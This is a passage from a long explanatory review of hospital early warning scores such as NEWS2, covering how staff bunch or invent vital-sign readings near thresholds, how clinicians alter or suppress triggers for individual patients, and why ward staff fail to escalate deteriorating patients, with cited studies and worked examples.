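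The Adelaide results make it somewhat more likely that thresholds or targets explain part of the pattern in Denmark and the UK, although the studies used different methods. The threshold in Adelaide was an odd number, 95%, and the excess appeared there. Staff showed no general preference for even saturations, although they did favour even numbers for pulse and blood pressure. The high share among patients receiving oxygen fits both explanations. Those patients have a target to meet, and they already have 2 points on NEWS2 for the oxygen, so one more point is more likely to take them to a trigger.

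### Oxford's readings of 36.0 °C

In the complete sets from Oxford, 15% of temperatures were exactly 36.0 °C, compared with the roughly 4% expected from a smooth distribution. Jackson and colleagues estimated that staff had wrongly recorded 11.3% of all temperatures as 36.0 °C. They estimated that staff had rounded only about 2% of pulse and blood pressure readings to the nearest ten, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain the excess.

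The researchers suspect that in many cases nobody took the patient's temperature. Staff measured pulse, blood pressure and saturation with one machine but needed a separate thermometer, which could be missing or broken. They may also have assumed that a patient who looked well had a normal temperature. The pattern of 36.0 °C readings fits this explanation. These readings were most common between 6 and 8 a.m., during the first routine round of the day. They made up 16% of temperatures after a normal reading but only 6% after an abnormal one, and they were less common on cancer and blood disease wards, where a fever can be an emergency.

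When these records began, Oxford was using CEWS, on which 36.0 °C was the lowest temperature that scored 0. A nurse who saw 35.8 °C could therefore have avoided a point by entering 36.0 °C. On NEWS2, the nurse would have had to enter 36.1 °C, because 36.0 °C scores 1. Most of the readings probably date from the CEWS period, because NHS England's *Patient Safety Alert adoption of NEWS2* (2018) set March 2019 as the target for every acute hospital to adopt NEWS2, three months before the Oxford records end.

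Staff recording temperatures without measuring them still seems the better explanation for most of the excess, given its size and its link to normal earlier readings. The histogram could help settle the question, because it should show a gap just below 36.0 °C if staff were avoiding score points. Invented readings would replace true temperatures from the whole range and so should not leave that gap.

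An invented temperature of 36.0 °C can do harm even when it leaves the total unchanged. The feverish man's true temperature of 38.4 °C and the invented 36.0 °C both score 1 point on NEWS2, so his total would still be 6, but the doctor would no longer see the fever. In a patient with a normal temperature and 4 points from other signs, the same entry would raise the total to 5 and trigger an unnecessary call to a doctor.

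### Why readings collect at thresholds

Staff may be producing the excess of pulses at 99 by choosing one value from a changing display. This is a simpler explanation than rounding or adjusting oxygen to a target, neither of which can account for the excess. A patient's pulse may move between 97 and 103 while the nurse watches, but the chart has room for only one number. A nurse who waits for 99 still records a true value, but if many nurses do this, the records will understate how many patients have crossed the threshold.

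Kleinig and colleagues suggest two motives, either of which could be unconscious. The nurse may think the patient is well and the threshold is in the wrong place, or may want to avoid the consequences of an abnormal reading, which can mean extra observations and comments from colleagues. Their data cannot distinguish between the two.

When a patient's pulse has read both 99 and 103, a nurse who chooses to record 99 because the patient looks well is overriding the trigger. The nurse may be right, but a doctor who reads the chart later will not know that the pulse had also been 103. A nurse who chooses 99 because six other patients are waiting may not have assessed this patient's condition at all.

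Nurses' judgement may also make an inaccurate number more useful. Gonem and colleagues describe an earlier American study by Churpek and colleagues in which breathing rates recorded by nurses predicted intensive care admission better than automated ones. Churpek and colleagues suggested that nurses might adjust the rate up or down according to how worried they were. In another study, however, only the automated rates predicted death in hospital.

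Any such adjustments also enter the records that developers use to build deterioration indices. Kleinig and colleagues warn that a model trained on readings entered by staff may perform poorly when it receives readings directly from a sensor. Bunching probably has less effect on an index with smooth risk curves, such as the Rothman Index, than on a points-based chart. The index assigns almost the same risk to a pulse of 99 as to a pulse of 101, while on the chart that difference can determine whether anyone responds.

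### How an auditor could look for bunching

An auditor needs the individual readings as well as the total scores, and a record of which chart was in use on each date. The auditor can first repeat the Adelaide calculation for each vital sign. If staff are moving readings across a threshold, there should be more readings than expected on the non-triggering side and fewer on the triggering side.

The auditor can then try to separate avoidance from habit:

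- **Machine readings.** Where monitors store their own data, the auditor can compare each entry with what the machine showed at that minute. Staff who pick the most reassuring value will have entries that are consistently closer to normal than the machine's average.
- **A change of chart.** When Oxford moved from CEWS to NEWS2, the lowest systolic pressure scoring 0 rose from 102 to 111, and the highest pulse scoring 0 fell from 104 to 90. A preference for certain digits should survive such a change, but bunching caused by the threshold should move with it. A new peak at 111 would be especially convincing, because 111 is neither even nor round.
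- **Readings that decide the response.** If a patient's other signs add up to 3, recording 20 breaths instead of 22 keeps the NEWS2 total at 3 instead of 5 and avoids an urgent review. If the other signs add up to 0, it makes much less difference. Short counts should affect both groups, whereas trigger avoidance should be more common in the first. The auditor would have to allow for sicker patients' faster breathing.
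- **Staffing and outcomes.** If nurses are mostly avoiding work, bunching should increase when the ward is short of staff, a link that Kleinig and colleagues recommend studying. If they are mostly correcting for a badly placed threshold, patients recorded at 99 should do about as well as those recorded at 95.

These tests can identify a ward or shift where recording needs attention, but they cannot show that a particular reading is false. Many recorded pulses of 99 are accurate, so an excess on a histogram would be poor evidence against an individual nurse.

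## Adjusting or suppressing triggers for an individual patient

A fixed trigger works badly for a patient whose usual readings fall outside the normal range. A woman with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, might have an oxygen saturation of 90% on a good day. On NEWS2's ordinary oxygen scale, that alone scores 3, and a 3 on any one sign requires hourly observations and an urgent review, even if she is well enough to go home. Drugs can cause the same problem. Someone taking several medicines for heart failure may live with a systolic blood pressure of 95, which scores 2.

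The opposite error, a missed deterioration, is easier to overlook. If a man's systolic pressure falls from its usual 170 mmHg to 115 mmHg, he still scores zero for blood pressure, even though it has dropped by about a third.

Hospitals mostly deal with false alarms by letting clinicians change the trigger for an individual patient. This overrides the original trigger in advance, and the doctor who makes the change is often not there when the patient reaches it. The practice is at least more transparent than recording the most reassuring pulse on the monitor, because the true reading stays on the chart.

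### The second oxygen scale

NEWS2's second oxygen scale is for patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure, whose lungs cannot clear enough carbon dioxide. Too much oxygen can worsen the carbon dioxide build-up, so doctors usually aim for a saturation of 88–92%. In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), that range scores 0 and lower saturations score 1 to 3 points. Saturations of 93% or more also score 1 to 3 points if the patient is receiving oxygen, but 0 if the patient is breathing air.

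The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* leaves the choice of scale to a competent clinical decision-maker. A blood gas test must have confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure in the patient, during this admission or an earlier one. The lack of a time limit suits chronic lung disease, but a mistaken label could carry over from one stay to the next unless someone checks the original result.

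The feverish man from the earlier example scores 5 for his other signs, and his saturation of 94% on air brings the total to 6. His total depends on the scale like this:

| Saturation | Total on the ordinary scale | Total on the second scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| 94% on air | 6 | 5 |
| 88% on air | 8 | 5 |
| 90% on oxygen | 10 | 7 |
| 97% on oxygen | 7 | 10 |

At 94% on air, the second scale lowers his total from 6 to 5, but both totals require an urgent review. Suppose instead that he has pneumonia and otherwise healthy lungs, and staff have put him on the second scale by mistake. If his saturation drops to 88%, his total stays at 5, when it should be 8 and bring an emergency team. If staff then give him oxygen and he reaches 97%, a good result for him, his total doubles to 10. A nurse might reasonably respond by turning down oxygen that he needs.

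The ordinary scale is misleading for the woman with COPD. She scores 3 at 90% on air but only 2 if staff give her enough oxygen to reach 96%, and that much oxygen could harm her if she retains carbon dioxide.

Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) compared NEWS with NEWS2 by trying both scales on the records of 251,266 admissions to five hospitals in Oxford and Portsmouth. They checked whether each set of observations came within 24 hours of the patient's death. With the trigger at 5, the results were:

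| Patients | Sets before a death that triggered: ordinary scale | Second scale | Other sets that triggered: ordinary scale | Second scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documented hypercapnic failure | 91% | 81% | 42% | 31% |
| At risk of it, judging by diagnosis | 79% | 73% | 18% | 19% |
| Neither | 72% | 74% | 6% | 13% |

In patients with documented hypercapnic failure, the second scale cut false alarms by about a quarter but missed twice as many of the observation sets that preceded a death. In patients who were only at risk of hypercapnic failure, it missed more of these sets and did not reduce workload, which supports the College's insistence on a blood gas test. In everyone else, it doubled the false alarms. The study could not show whether the scale discourages staff from giving too much oxygen, which was one of the reasons for introducing it.

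Researchers disagree about using the second SpO2 scale for patients with COPD. *NEWS 2 – too little evidence to implement?* reviewed 62 patients who had scored 7 or more on the original NEWS during a flare-up and later died. The second scale would have put 27 of them in a lower response band, though a patient who drops from 7 to 5 still gets an urgent review. But *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* describes a study by Echevarria and colleagues of 2,600 emergency patients with COPD, in which the score predicted best when every patient was on the second scale. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes a respiratory unit that applied the second scale to any observations marked "Chronic Respiratory Disease", a broader label than the College's.

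### Altered calling criteria in Australia and New Zealand

In hospitals that use single criteria, a doctor can write a new limit on the patient's chart so that, for instance, a breathing rate of 32 no longer requires a call to the emergency team. Monash Health Library's *Modifications to MET call criteria* (2024), a literature review for an Australian health service, cites a comparison of policies at five services in Victoria. All five required such changes to be made by medical staff.

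New Zealand's national chart has a space for altering the score. According to the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Patient deterioration and supplemental oxygen*, clinicians may do this when chronic disease, drugs or other factors push a patient's vital signs outside the normal range. They must consider the danger of treating an abnormal sign as normal. The Commission advises them to discuss the change with a senior clinician and review it regularly.

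How long a change lasts depends on the reason for it. A patient with COPD who always needs oxygen may need the change for the whole admission. After an anaesthetic, the change must have a time limit. The Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of hospitals that don't count the points for oxygen until four hours after the patient returns to the ward. If the patient still needs oxygen then, a doctor should look for collapsed lung tissue or inhaled stomach contents. The time limit also brings someone back to the patient if recovery is slower than expected.

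### Denmark's override system

Doctors in the Capital Region of Denmark can enter acceptable values for a patient's vital signs, and the software then adjusts every later NEWS total. *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment* (Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of entry. A temporary value lapses after 24 hours, so a doctor has to decide each day whether to renew it. A chronic value lasts until someone revises it or the patient goes home, so someone has to remember to check it.

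Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues studied the system in 11,266 patients in *Modifications of the National Early Warning Score for patients with chronic respiratory disease* (2018). The system had lowered scores in 40% of them. Of the scores high enough to require a doctor at the bedside, it moved 51.5% into a lower band. Fewer of the remaining alerts were false, but the adjusted score also missed more patients who died or entered intensive care within 48 hours. The researchers concluded that their methods could not establish whether the system was safe. If a doctor had already examined a patient and started treatment, a lower score might not have harmed that patient.

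### Holding back repeat alerts

Software can also suppress alerts without anyone deciding to do so for the individual patient. With an index that updates as often as Epic's, one patient who stays above the trigger could set off dozens of alerts in a day. To avoid this, a hospital can send the first alert and lock out repeats for a fixed period. Whoever sets the hospital's alert rules authorises the lock-out for all patients. It ends when the time runs out, whether or not anyone has seen the patient.

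Pankhurst and colleagues estimated that, with a NEWS2 trigger of 5, a single daily review of each patient who triggered would take a third of the staff needed to review every alert. That estimate does not count the patients who got worse after the day's review.

Suppose the trigger is 60 and the lock-out lasts 12 hours. A patient's score reaches 61 at noon, and a nurse finds nothing wrong. At five o'clock the score is 85, but the software sends no alert until midnight. A safer rule would send a new alert if the score rose by a set amount or passed a second, higher trigger. It would also start the lock-out only after somebody had recorded a review, so that an unread alert couldn't block later ones.

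### A trial of letting nurses change the score

With the Individual Early Warning Score, nurses decide at every set of observations whether to adjust the patient's score. They first calculate an ordinary NEWS total. They can then subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6, based on their experience, their impression of the patient and, if they wish, relatives' worries. A nurse could therefore move a patient across the College's thresholds by changing a 7 to a 3 or a 1 to a 7. The trial's steering committee chose these limits by discussion. The software warned staff who had neither accepted nor changed the total.

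Nielsen and colleagues set out the design in their 2020 protocol. The researchers randomly assigned eight Danish hospitals to begin with either the new score or NEWS, and each hospital switched to the other score after six and a half months. This crossover let the researchers compare each hospital with itself, though in a different season. Patients were adults who stayed more than 24 hours. Some wards added their own safeguards, such as requiring two experienced nurses to agree on a change.

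In a two-week pilot, nurses lowered 876 of 4,585 scores and raised 116. The researchers expected lower scores to lead to fewer observations and wanted to check that this would not increase deaths. They therefore designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case half a percentage point in deaths within 30 days.

Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, reported the results for 90,964 patients:

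| | Individual score | NEWS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 46,470 | 44,494 |
| Died within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Scores per patient per day | 3.10 | 3.14 |

The estimated difference in mortality was 0.22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 points lower to 0.48 points higher. The upper end was just inside the margin of 0.5, so the trial did show non-inferiority. But the result is still compatible with almost five extra deaths per 1,000 patients. In return, staff took about one fewer set of observations for every 25 days a patient spent in hospital, which is a very small saving. (The paper gives the relative reduction as 0.64%, about half what the averages imply, perhaps because of statistical adjustment.)

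Surgical patients had higher mortality with the individual score, and the researchers advise caution in using it for them. Mortality was also higher in the hospitals that used the score in autumn and winter, which the researchers attribute to the season.

During the NEWS periods, doctors could still use the Danish override system, so the trial compared adjustment by nurses with adjustment by doctors. It cannot show whether either is safer than leaving the score alone. The override may help explain why the workload hardly changed, since doctors could already have lowered many of the scores that nurses would have lowered.

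### What happens to patients with altered triggers

Estimates of how often clinicians alter triggers vary widely. In *The use of altered rapid response calling criteria in a tertiary referral facility*, Crouch, Trahair and Aitken (2021) found alterations in 1.7% of 45,912 admissions. Sprogis, Street and colleagues (2021) found them in 6% of 430 patients on a single day at two Melbourne hospitals. In *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015) followed 206 general medical and surgical patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital through their whole stay and found that 44% had at least one altered trigger.

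Adelaide's high figure is partly due to its chart, which had three levels of trigger. The lowest level required only a visit from a senior ward nurse, so there were many more triggers to alter. But staff had also altered 42% of the triggers that would have brought the medical emergency team. They had altered 53% of triggers for a breathing rate of 26 to 30 but only 3% of those for a temperature above 38.6 °C, perhaps because a long-standing illness is more likely to explain fast breathing than a high fever.

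Patients with altered triggers generally do worse. In the study by Crouch and colleagues, 0.9% of these patients had a cardiac arrest, compared with 0.2% of all admissions. Baylis, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) studied 14,159 patients admitted through a Melbourne emergency department. Staff had altered the criteria for 5.1% of them. After statistical adjustment, the patients with altered criteria had 3.9 times the odds of dying within 72 hours and twice the odds of an unplanned move to intensive care.

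This is weak evidence that alterations cause harm, because doctors make them for people who are old, chronically ill or close to death. In Adelaide, patients who died were more likely to have had an altered trigger than those who survived, but 28 of the 29 who died had a do-not-resuscitate order. Statistical adjustment can allow for age and recorded illnesses but probably not for everything a doctor noticed at the bedside.

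Chinthamuneedi, Phaltane and colleagues (2023), in *Modifications to rapid response team (medical emergency team) activation criteria*, followed 271 patients with altered criteria in Toowoomba, Queensland. Among those who went on to meet the altered criteria, 93.3% had an adverse event, compared with 3.8% of the rest. The percentages imply 56 of 60 patients and 8 of 211. A large gap is expected, because a patient has to be very ill to pass a limit that a doctor has already relaxed. The definition of an adverse event also included delayed treatment on the ward, which is much less serious than a cardiac arrest. Still, the result suggests that patients who reach an altered limit should get an immediate response.

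Sprogis and colleagues found that none of their 26 patients with altered criteria went to intensive care, had a cardiac arrest or died in hospital. With so few patients, though, the true rate of such events could have been as high as one in ten.

Altering triggers may not reduce the response team's workload much. In Toowoomba, patients with altered criteria set off as many team calls as other patients. A study from Launceston, Tasmania, summarised by Monash Health Library, found that altering triggers around the time of a team call did not reduce repeat calls. The study also suggests that several alterations on one chart should prompt a conversation about the goals of treatment if more intensive care would be inappropriate. That seems right. With an agreed ceiling of care, the team knows what to do, but a relaxed trigger may keep the team from coming at all, even to relieve pain or breathlessness.

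Nobody appears to have measured how many alterations are inappropriate, or how many stay in force without a review. Those numbers would be a better measure of safety than the death rates.

### Thresholds that change with age

Adjusting chart thresholds by age would leave doctors with fewer adjustments to make for individual patients. Emond, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Older age and sex differences in the proportion of vital signs flagged as abnormal*, used records from 123,420 patients aged 45 or over at a Montreal hospital. To study stable patients, they used inpatients' last readings before discharge and outpatients' readings. They calculated how many readings fell outside the usual limits.

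A systolic pressure above 140 was the most common abnormality, affecting 13% of women aged 45 to 54 and 40% of women aged 85 or over. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of patients in any group had a temperature above 37.8 °C. The researchers also calculated limits that would flag the highest and lowest 2.5% of readings in each group. For women, the upper limit for systolic pressure rose from 158 in the youngest group to 178 in the oldest, and the lower limit rose from 94 to 100.

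The upper limits would make little difference to NEWS2, which gives no points for high blood pressure below 220. The lower limits suggest that adjusting the chart for age could trigger a call for help sooner, since a pressure of 97 is more unusual in a woman of 85 than in one of 50. A lower threshold for fever may also lead to earlier calls. In every group, 97.5% of temperatures were at or below about 37.3 °C, while NEWS2 adds no point until 38.1 °C.

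However, an unusual reading is not necessarily dangerous, and Emond and colleagues did not test their limits against patient outcomes. They call for studies that do. Some of the high blood pressure they found in older people may have needed treatment, and raising the limit would then hide it.

Another approach is to keep the thresholds and add age to the score. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* added age and sex to NEWS, using the records of 95,553 Dutch emergency patients. The new score predicted deaths in hospital better than NEWS did. Part of that gain must come from older patients being more likely to die whatever their vital signs, and a response team cannot change a patient's age.

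### Telling an adjustment from a silenced chart

Two invented chart entries show the difference:

- "Saturation 88–91% at clinic in March, carbon dioxide retention confirmed by blood gas. Accept 88–92%. Call if below 88%. Review tomorrow at 9 a.m." A named doctor has signed it.
- "Team aware. Accept NEWS of 7."

The first entry changes the limit for one vital sign, for a reason that another clinician can check, and leaves a trigger in place below the new limit. The second has no reason or expiry, and it accepts a total score regardless of which vital signs produce it. Suppose a doctor writes it for the feverish man when he is on oxygen and scoring 7. Overnight, his temperature returns to normal, which takes off a point, but his systolic pressure falls from 108 to 98, which adds one. The total is still 7, so nobody calls, although falling blood pressure in a patient with an infection is a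 warning sign of sepsis.

An auditor could first check that the written entry gives a reason, a new limit, a name and an expiry. A complete entry can still record a poor decision, so the auditor should also compare the new limit with readings from before the patient became ill. If a doctor has accepted a pulse of 125 in somebody whose pulse was 80 at every clinic visit, the new limit reflects the illness rather than the patient's normal pulse.

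The timing of an alteration is helpful but harder to interpret. Sprogis and colleagues found that 48% of patients with altered criteria had met the emergency team's standard criteria in the previous 24 hours. Some doctors may have wanted to stop the calls, while others may have examined the patient, begun treatment and allowed a few hours for it to work. If a doctor was waiting for treatment to work, the notes should contain an examination and a plan, and the alteration should end around when the treatment should have worked. Repeated renewals without a new examination would suggest that the aim was to silence the calls.

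The auditor should also find every reading that crossed the standard limit but not the altered one, since each would have triggered a call without the alteration. If the patients were at their usual values and stayed well, the alterations probably prevented needless visits. If many of them later needed intensive care or died unexpectedly, a senior clinician should review each case to judge whether an earlier call would have helped.

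## Deciding whether to call when the score triggers

Failure to escalate means that staff make the required call late or not at all after a patient reaches a trigger. The term covers both a nurse who did not notice the score and one who examined the patient and rightly decided that a call would achieve nothing. A hospital that wants to improve needs to know which is happening, because a reminder might help the first nurse but would only annoy the second.

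### How often staff miss a required call

*Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* (Ede, Kent and colleagues, 2024) cites failure rates of 10% to 50%. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen, 2017) cites studies that found failures by ward staff in 20% to 80% of serious adverse events, such as cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. At the Petersen team's own hospital in Copenhagen, staff had followed the whole protocol in only 12 of 144 such events (8%).

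The range is wide mainly because researchers count different things. *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols* (Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) checked every adult ward patient's chart at four Melbourne hospitals on one day in 2009. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) counted calls outside office hours for respiratory patients in Nottingham. The table also includes the Australian chart audits in *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients* and a Brazilian study summarized in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*.

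| Place | What researchers counted | Required response late or missing |
|---|---|---:|
| Brazil, one hospital | Patients whom the emergency team eventually saw | 21% |
| Melbourne, four hospitals | Patients who had met the emergency team's criteria in the past 24 hours | 43% |
| Victoria, four hospitals | Daily chart audits that showed a trigger | 73% |
| Copenhagen, one hospital | Serious adverse events in which staff missed or delayed any step | 92% |
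| Nottingham, one respiratory unit | Sets of observations with a NEWS2 of 5 or more | 93% |

The Brazilian figure is low partly because it leaves out patients for whom nobody called. The Nottingham figure is high because it counts every set of observations. If a patient scores 6 all night and staff check him hourly, about ten sets will have no call even if staff called at the start and made a good treatment plan. In the Nottingham data, staff made at least one call in 43% of admissions.

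The Copenhagen figure covers only patients who came to harm, and a case counts as compliant only if staff did everything on time. Staff took observations late in 81% of the events, so full compliance could not have exceeded 19%, even if they had made every call. The results for single steps are more informative. Nurses escalated appropriately for 60% of patients who scored 3 or more, and doctors for 41% of those who scored 6 or more. Only half of the patients who scored 9 or more saw a senior doctor or the emergency team.

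Hospitals also have different rules about when to call. Copenhagen's protocol required nurses to inform a doctor at a total score of 3, whereas the Royal College of Physicians would usually ask only for a nurse's assessment. In Nottingham, a team of experienced nurses filters alerts before they reach the doctors, so many of the missing calls there may have been decisions not to call a doctor, which the hospital allows. Nurses may also speak to a doctor in the corridor without recording it, and an auditor would then count the call as missing.

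### When not calling is right

Staff can be right not to call if the patient's ceiling of care rules out anything the team could add. But ceilings explain little of the shortfall in calls in Victoria. Patients had orders limiting their treatment in 32% of the audits where staff should have called a ward doctor and did not, and in 28% of those where they did. For triggers that required the emergency team, such orders were less common when staff did not call (36%) than when they did (51%).

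A call may also be unnecessary if the reading is normal for the patient. In O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues' *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (2021), a synthesis of 18 interview and observation studies, staff described ignoring the score for people with long-term lung disease. Some said that doctors rarely reviewed or adjusted these patients' triggers. A nurse who ignores the score is making an adjustment that a doctor should have written down, but without a new limit, a signature or an expiry date.

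The third good reason is that a plan is already in place. Suppose the feverish man from the earlier examples scores 6 at midnight. A doctor examines him and starts antibiotics, and at one o'clock he scores 6 again. A second call would probably add nothing. If he still scores 6 at five o'clock, the treatment may not be working, and somebody should look at him again.

Staff can easily miss when a reasonable wait has become a failed treatment. In *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) observed 12 wards in Oxford for 55 hours and found that staff often did not call again when an abnormal score stayed the same. The researchers judged this a bigger problem than failing to notice deterioration in the first place. Recording in the plan when to call again would help, because the nurse on the next shift would not have to guess how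 long the doctor meant to wait.

### Calling on the score alone

Some staff do call just because the score has triggered. In their later study at two English hospital trusts, Ede and colleagues watched 151 escalations and found that the score had prompted 49% of them. Symptoms such as bleeding or chest pain prompted many of the others.

Of the 137 calls whose purpose the researchers could classify, 36% were mainly to pass on information. The patient's score had triggered and the policy required a report, but the caller was not very worried and usually did not want a doctor to come. Some of these calls were meant to prevent a response, for example because the patient was receiving palliative care or was on the wrong oxygen scale. In Oxford, a nurse who realized that the observers were interested in early-warning scores tapped a registrar on the shoulder and told him about a few abnormal readings.

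Fear of getting into trouble is one reason for such calls. A newly qualified London nurse told Nadaf and colleagues that she expected the outreach team to tell her manager if she did not escalate. Calling also hands over some of the responsibility. Another nurse in the study, who might have ten patients, said that escalating brought help and made a sick patient "someone else's problem". An Irish intern complained to researchers that some nurses call and then "wash their hands" of the patient.

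Calls that follow the rule can still be useful. In Nottingham, 58% of all calls led to a change in treatment, such as fluids or antibiotics. The figure was lowest, at 38%, when the score was exactly 5. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses may make many of those calls because of the protocol and not because they are worried. The 38% would probably fall if staff called for every score of 5, because they had called for only 3% of them and presumably chose the patients who most needed it.

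### Overriding the score

The Melbourne study gives the best evidence that staff often know about a trigger and decide not to call. Besides the one-day survey, Shearer and colleagues looked for patients who had met the emergency team's criteria for at least four hours before a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. They found 31 cases in which staff had not called, or had called late, and interviewed 91 people involved. Of those interviewed, 69% had recognized that the patient met the criteria and 76% had been quite or very concerned.

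Most staff had done something else instead of calling the emergency team. About half were waiting for a doctor's review, and about half for a test or treatment. A third had already involved the intensive care team. When the researchers asked why nobody had called, 54% said the situation had seemed under control on the ward, and 30% said intensive care already knew about the patient but had no bed.

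The researchers spoke to several people about each case, all of whom knew by then that the patient had become seriously ill. Some may have remembered more concern than they felt at the time, or preferred to say they had made a decision rather than admit they had not noticed.

Staff who override a trigger usually see nothing bad happen, which encourages them to do it again. In the one-day survey, 22 of the 23 patients who had met the criteria came to no harm, whether or not anyone had called. The researchers called the emergency team for one of the ten patients whom staff had not escalated, and that patient had emergency surgery the same day, but a nurse might go months without seeing a case like that.

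In Copenhagen, overriding the protocol had become an informal rule. Petersen and colleagues held focus groups with 18 nurses and asked whether they informed a doctor at a score of 3, as it required. One answered "never" and another "only on arrival". Nurses on the medical ward regarded scores from 3 to 6 as normal and typically waited for a score between 7 and 9 before consulting the doctor on call, while those on the surgical ward called sooner.

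Their reasoning was sensible for any one patient. Petersen and colleagues cite research in which only 0.41% of patients with scores in this range died within 48 hours of admission. But these patients made up almost a third of admissions, so they accounted for nearly 40% of all deaths in the first two days. Staff who examine a patient with a score of 5 and decide not to call are using clinical judgement, but if they never call about scores below 7, they have adopted a new trigger that nobody has approved or tested.

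Senior nurses in the London study described overriding the score by telling the outreach team not to come, because the patient was already on the right treatment. One asked, "What else could Outreach do that we can't do?" The team may have nothing to add when a patient has a clear diagnosis and is improving, but if the patient is not improving, it could bring a fresh opinion and quicker access to an intensive care bed.

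### Missed scores and alert fatigue

There is less evidence about staff who do not notice a trigger, partly because people cannot easily report what they missed. In Melbourne, 28 of the 91 people interviewed did not say they had recognized that the patient met the criteria. In Oxford, the observers met a nurse who did not know that her patient had a high score. On another ward, the nurse in charge kept a folder with every patient's score and what staff had done about it, which would make missing a high score much less likely.

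Alert fatigue is a plausible cause. A quarter of out-of-hours observations in Nottingham reached the trigger of 5. *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events* reports on 28 focus groups with 227 American nurses who received alerts from an electronic system. The nurses regarded most alerts as false and said the alerts interrupted other work. They were often unsure what to do next, and said they had usually known the patient was deteriorating before the alert arrived.

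These are good reasons to take alerts less seriously, but they do not show that nurses had stopped paying attention. A nurse who reads an alert, checks the patient and then dismisses the alert has overridden it, but she was still paying attention, even if it irritated her. None of these studies made the comparison needed to demonstrate alert fatigue, which is between responses to the same score after many false alarms and after few, adjusted for workload. Workload matters because a shift with many sick patients produces more alerts and leaves less time to answer them.

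### The people who can stop one trigger

A call usually passes through several people, any of whom can delay or stop it. Suppose the feverish man reaches a score of 6 at 10 p.m.

1. **The healthcare assistant** takes his observations as part of a round. A nurse in the London study said that assistants may spend an hour measuring ten patients and then report all the results together. If the man is first on the round, his nurse may not hear about him until eleven.
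2. **The junior nurse** will probably ask a more senior nurse on the ward what to do. Nadaf and colleagues found that this was often the first step, whatever the protocol required.
3. **The senior nurse** may decide to treat him on the ward and see how he responds.
4. **The ward doctor** may want to do the same. Copenhagen nurses described asking doctors whether to call the emergency team and hearing that they should not. One wondered whether the doctors were afraid of seeming unable to cope.
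5. **The response team** can discourage the call. Some Copenhagen nurses felt that they had to talk the team's nurse into coming.

If each of the five people in the chain passes the problem along 90% of the time, the man has only a 59% chance of being seen by the team, even though none of the five would think they were ignoring triggers.

Doctors may delay more than nurses do. In the Brazilian hospital, the call came late for 29% of patients when a doctor called the emergency team and 18% when a nurse did. One likely explanation is that doctors can order treatment themselves and want to see whether it works before asking for help. Patients whose calls came late were also more likely to die within 30 days, but this is harder to interpret, since staff may hesitate longer over patients who are already dying.

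Help can also be delayed when teams refer the nurse to one another. In one set of Oxford notes, a patient's oxygen level fell at eleven at night. The nurse called a junior doctor, who told her to call intensive care. Intensive care told her to call the ear, nose and throat team, which did not answer. Intensive care eventually came because the junior doctor asked, and the two teams then disagreed about whether the patient needed a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck. The nurse had recognized the problem and called at once, so better training in the score would not have helped.

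Some outreach teams bypass the referral chain by watching scores for the whole hospital on a screen. In London, they rang the ward if they saw a high score and the ward had not contacted them. An outreach nurse in the two-trust study said that this found about one unreferred patient per shift, who might have a long-standing high score or be receiving palliative care.

### Why staff hold back

O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 18 studies covering 599 staff in seven countries, including the Copenhagen focus groups. Their review identifies obstacles that recur across studies, but the number of studies that mention an obstacle does not measure how many calls it prevents.

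#### Workload

Eight of the studies reported staff shortages, which affect observations first. Copenhagen nurses said they put off observations when the ward was busy and had come to accept understaffing as part of the job. An Oxford nurse had recently worked a Saturday as the only permanent member of her ward's staff, with two agency nurses and a colleague who did not know the ward. Nurses also hesitated to call because the response team seemed busy.

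Making the call also takes time. When a patient is on another specialty's ward, finding the responsible doctor can take a lot of work, and one Oxford nurse in charge rang three teams to get a single patient reviewed. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, an interview study of nurses who call response teams, cites earlier research in which nurses were more willing to call if colleagues would look after their other patients meanwhile.

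#### Hierarchy and fear of criticism

Calling a response team can look like bypassing the patient's doctor. An American nurse recalled that when her hospital's team was new, doctors shouted, "how dare you call a rapid response on my patient". She said they had since become more receptive.

The response team's behaviour matters at least as much. Most of the Copenhagen nurses had had a frustrating, intimidating or distressing encounter with the emergency team, and many no longer called it on their own initiative. Eight of the studies in the review reported rude or dismissive responders. A team that complains about an unnecessary call may therefore deter staff from making a necessary one later.

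In *Hospital System Barriers to Rapid Response Team Activation* (2015), a study of American nurses, the need to justify the call was the greatest constraint and led to delays. Nurses considered whether they had an objective change to report, whether they should be able to handle the problem themselves and whether the team would support them. A raised score can help because it gives a junior nurse evidence to cite. Staff in the two-trust study said a patient with a high score was easier to escalate.

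Fear of criticism can therefore encourage or discourage calling. The junior nurses in London feared criticism for not calling, while the nurses in Copenhagen feared it for calling. The difference probably depends on whether nurses are more likely to face disapproval from a manager with an audit or from a doctor at the bedside.

#### Confidence and distrust of the score

Nurses may not call because they have too much confidence or too little. In the review, some were sure they could manage the patient, while others wondered whether they were overreacting.

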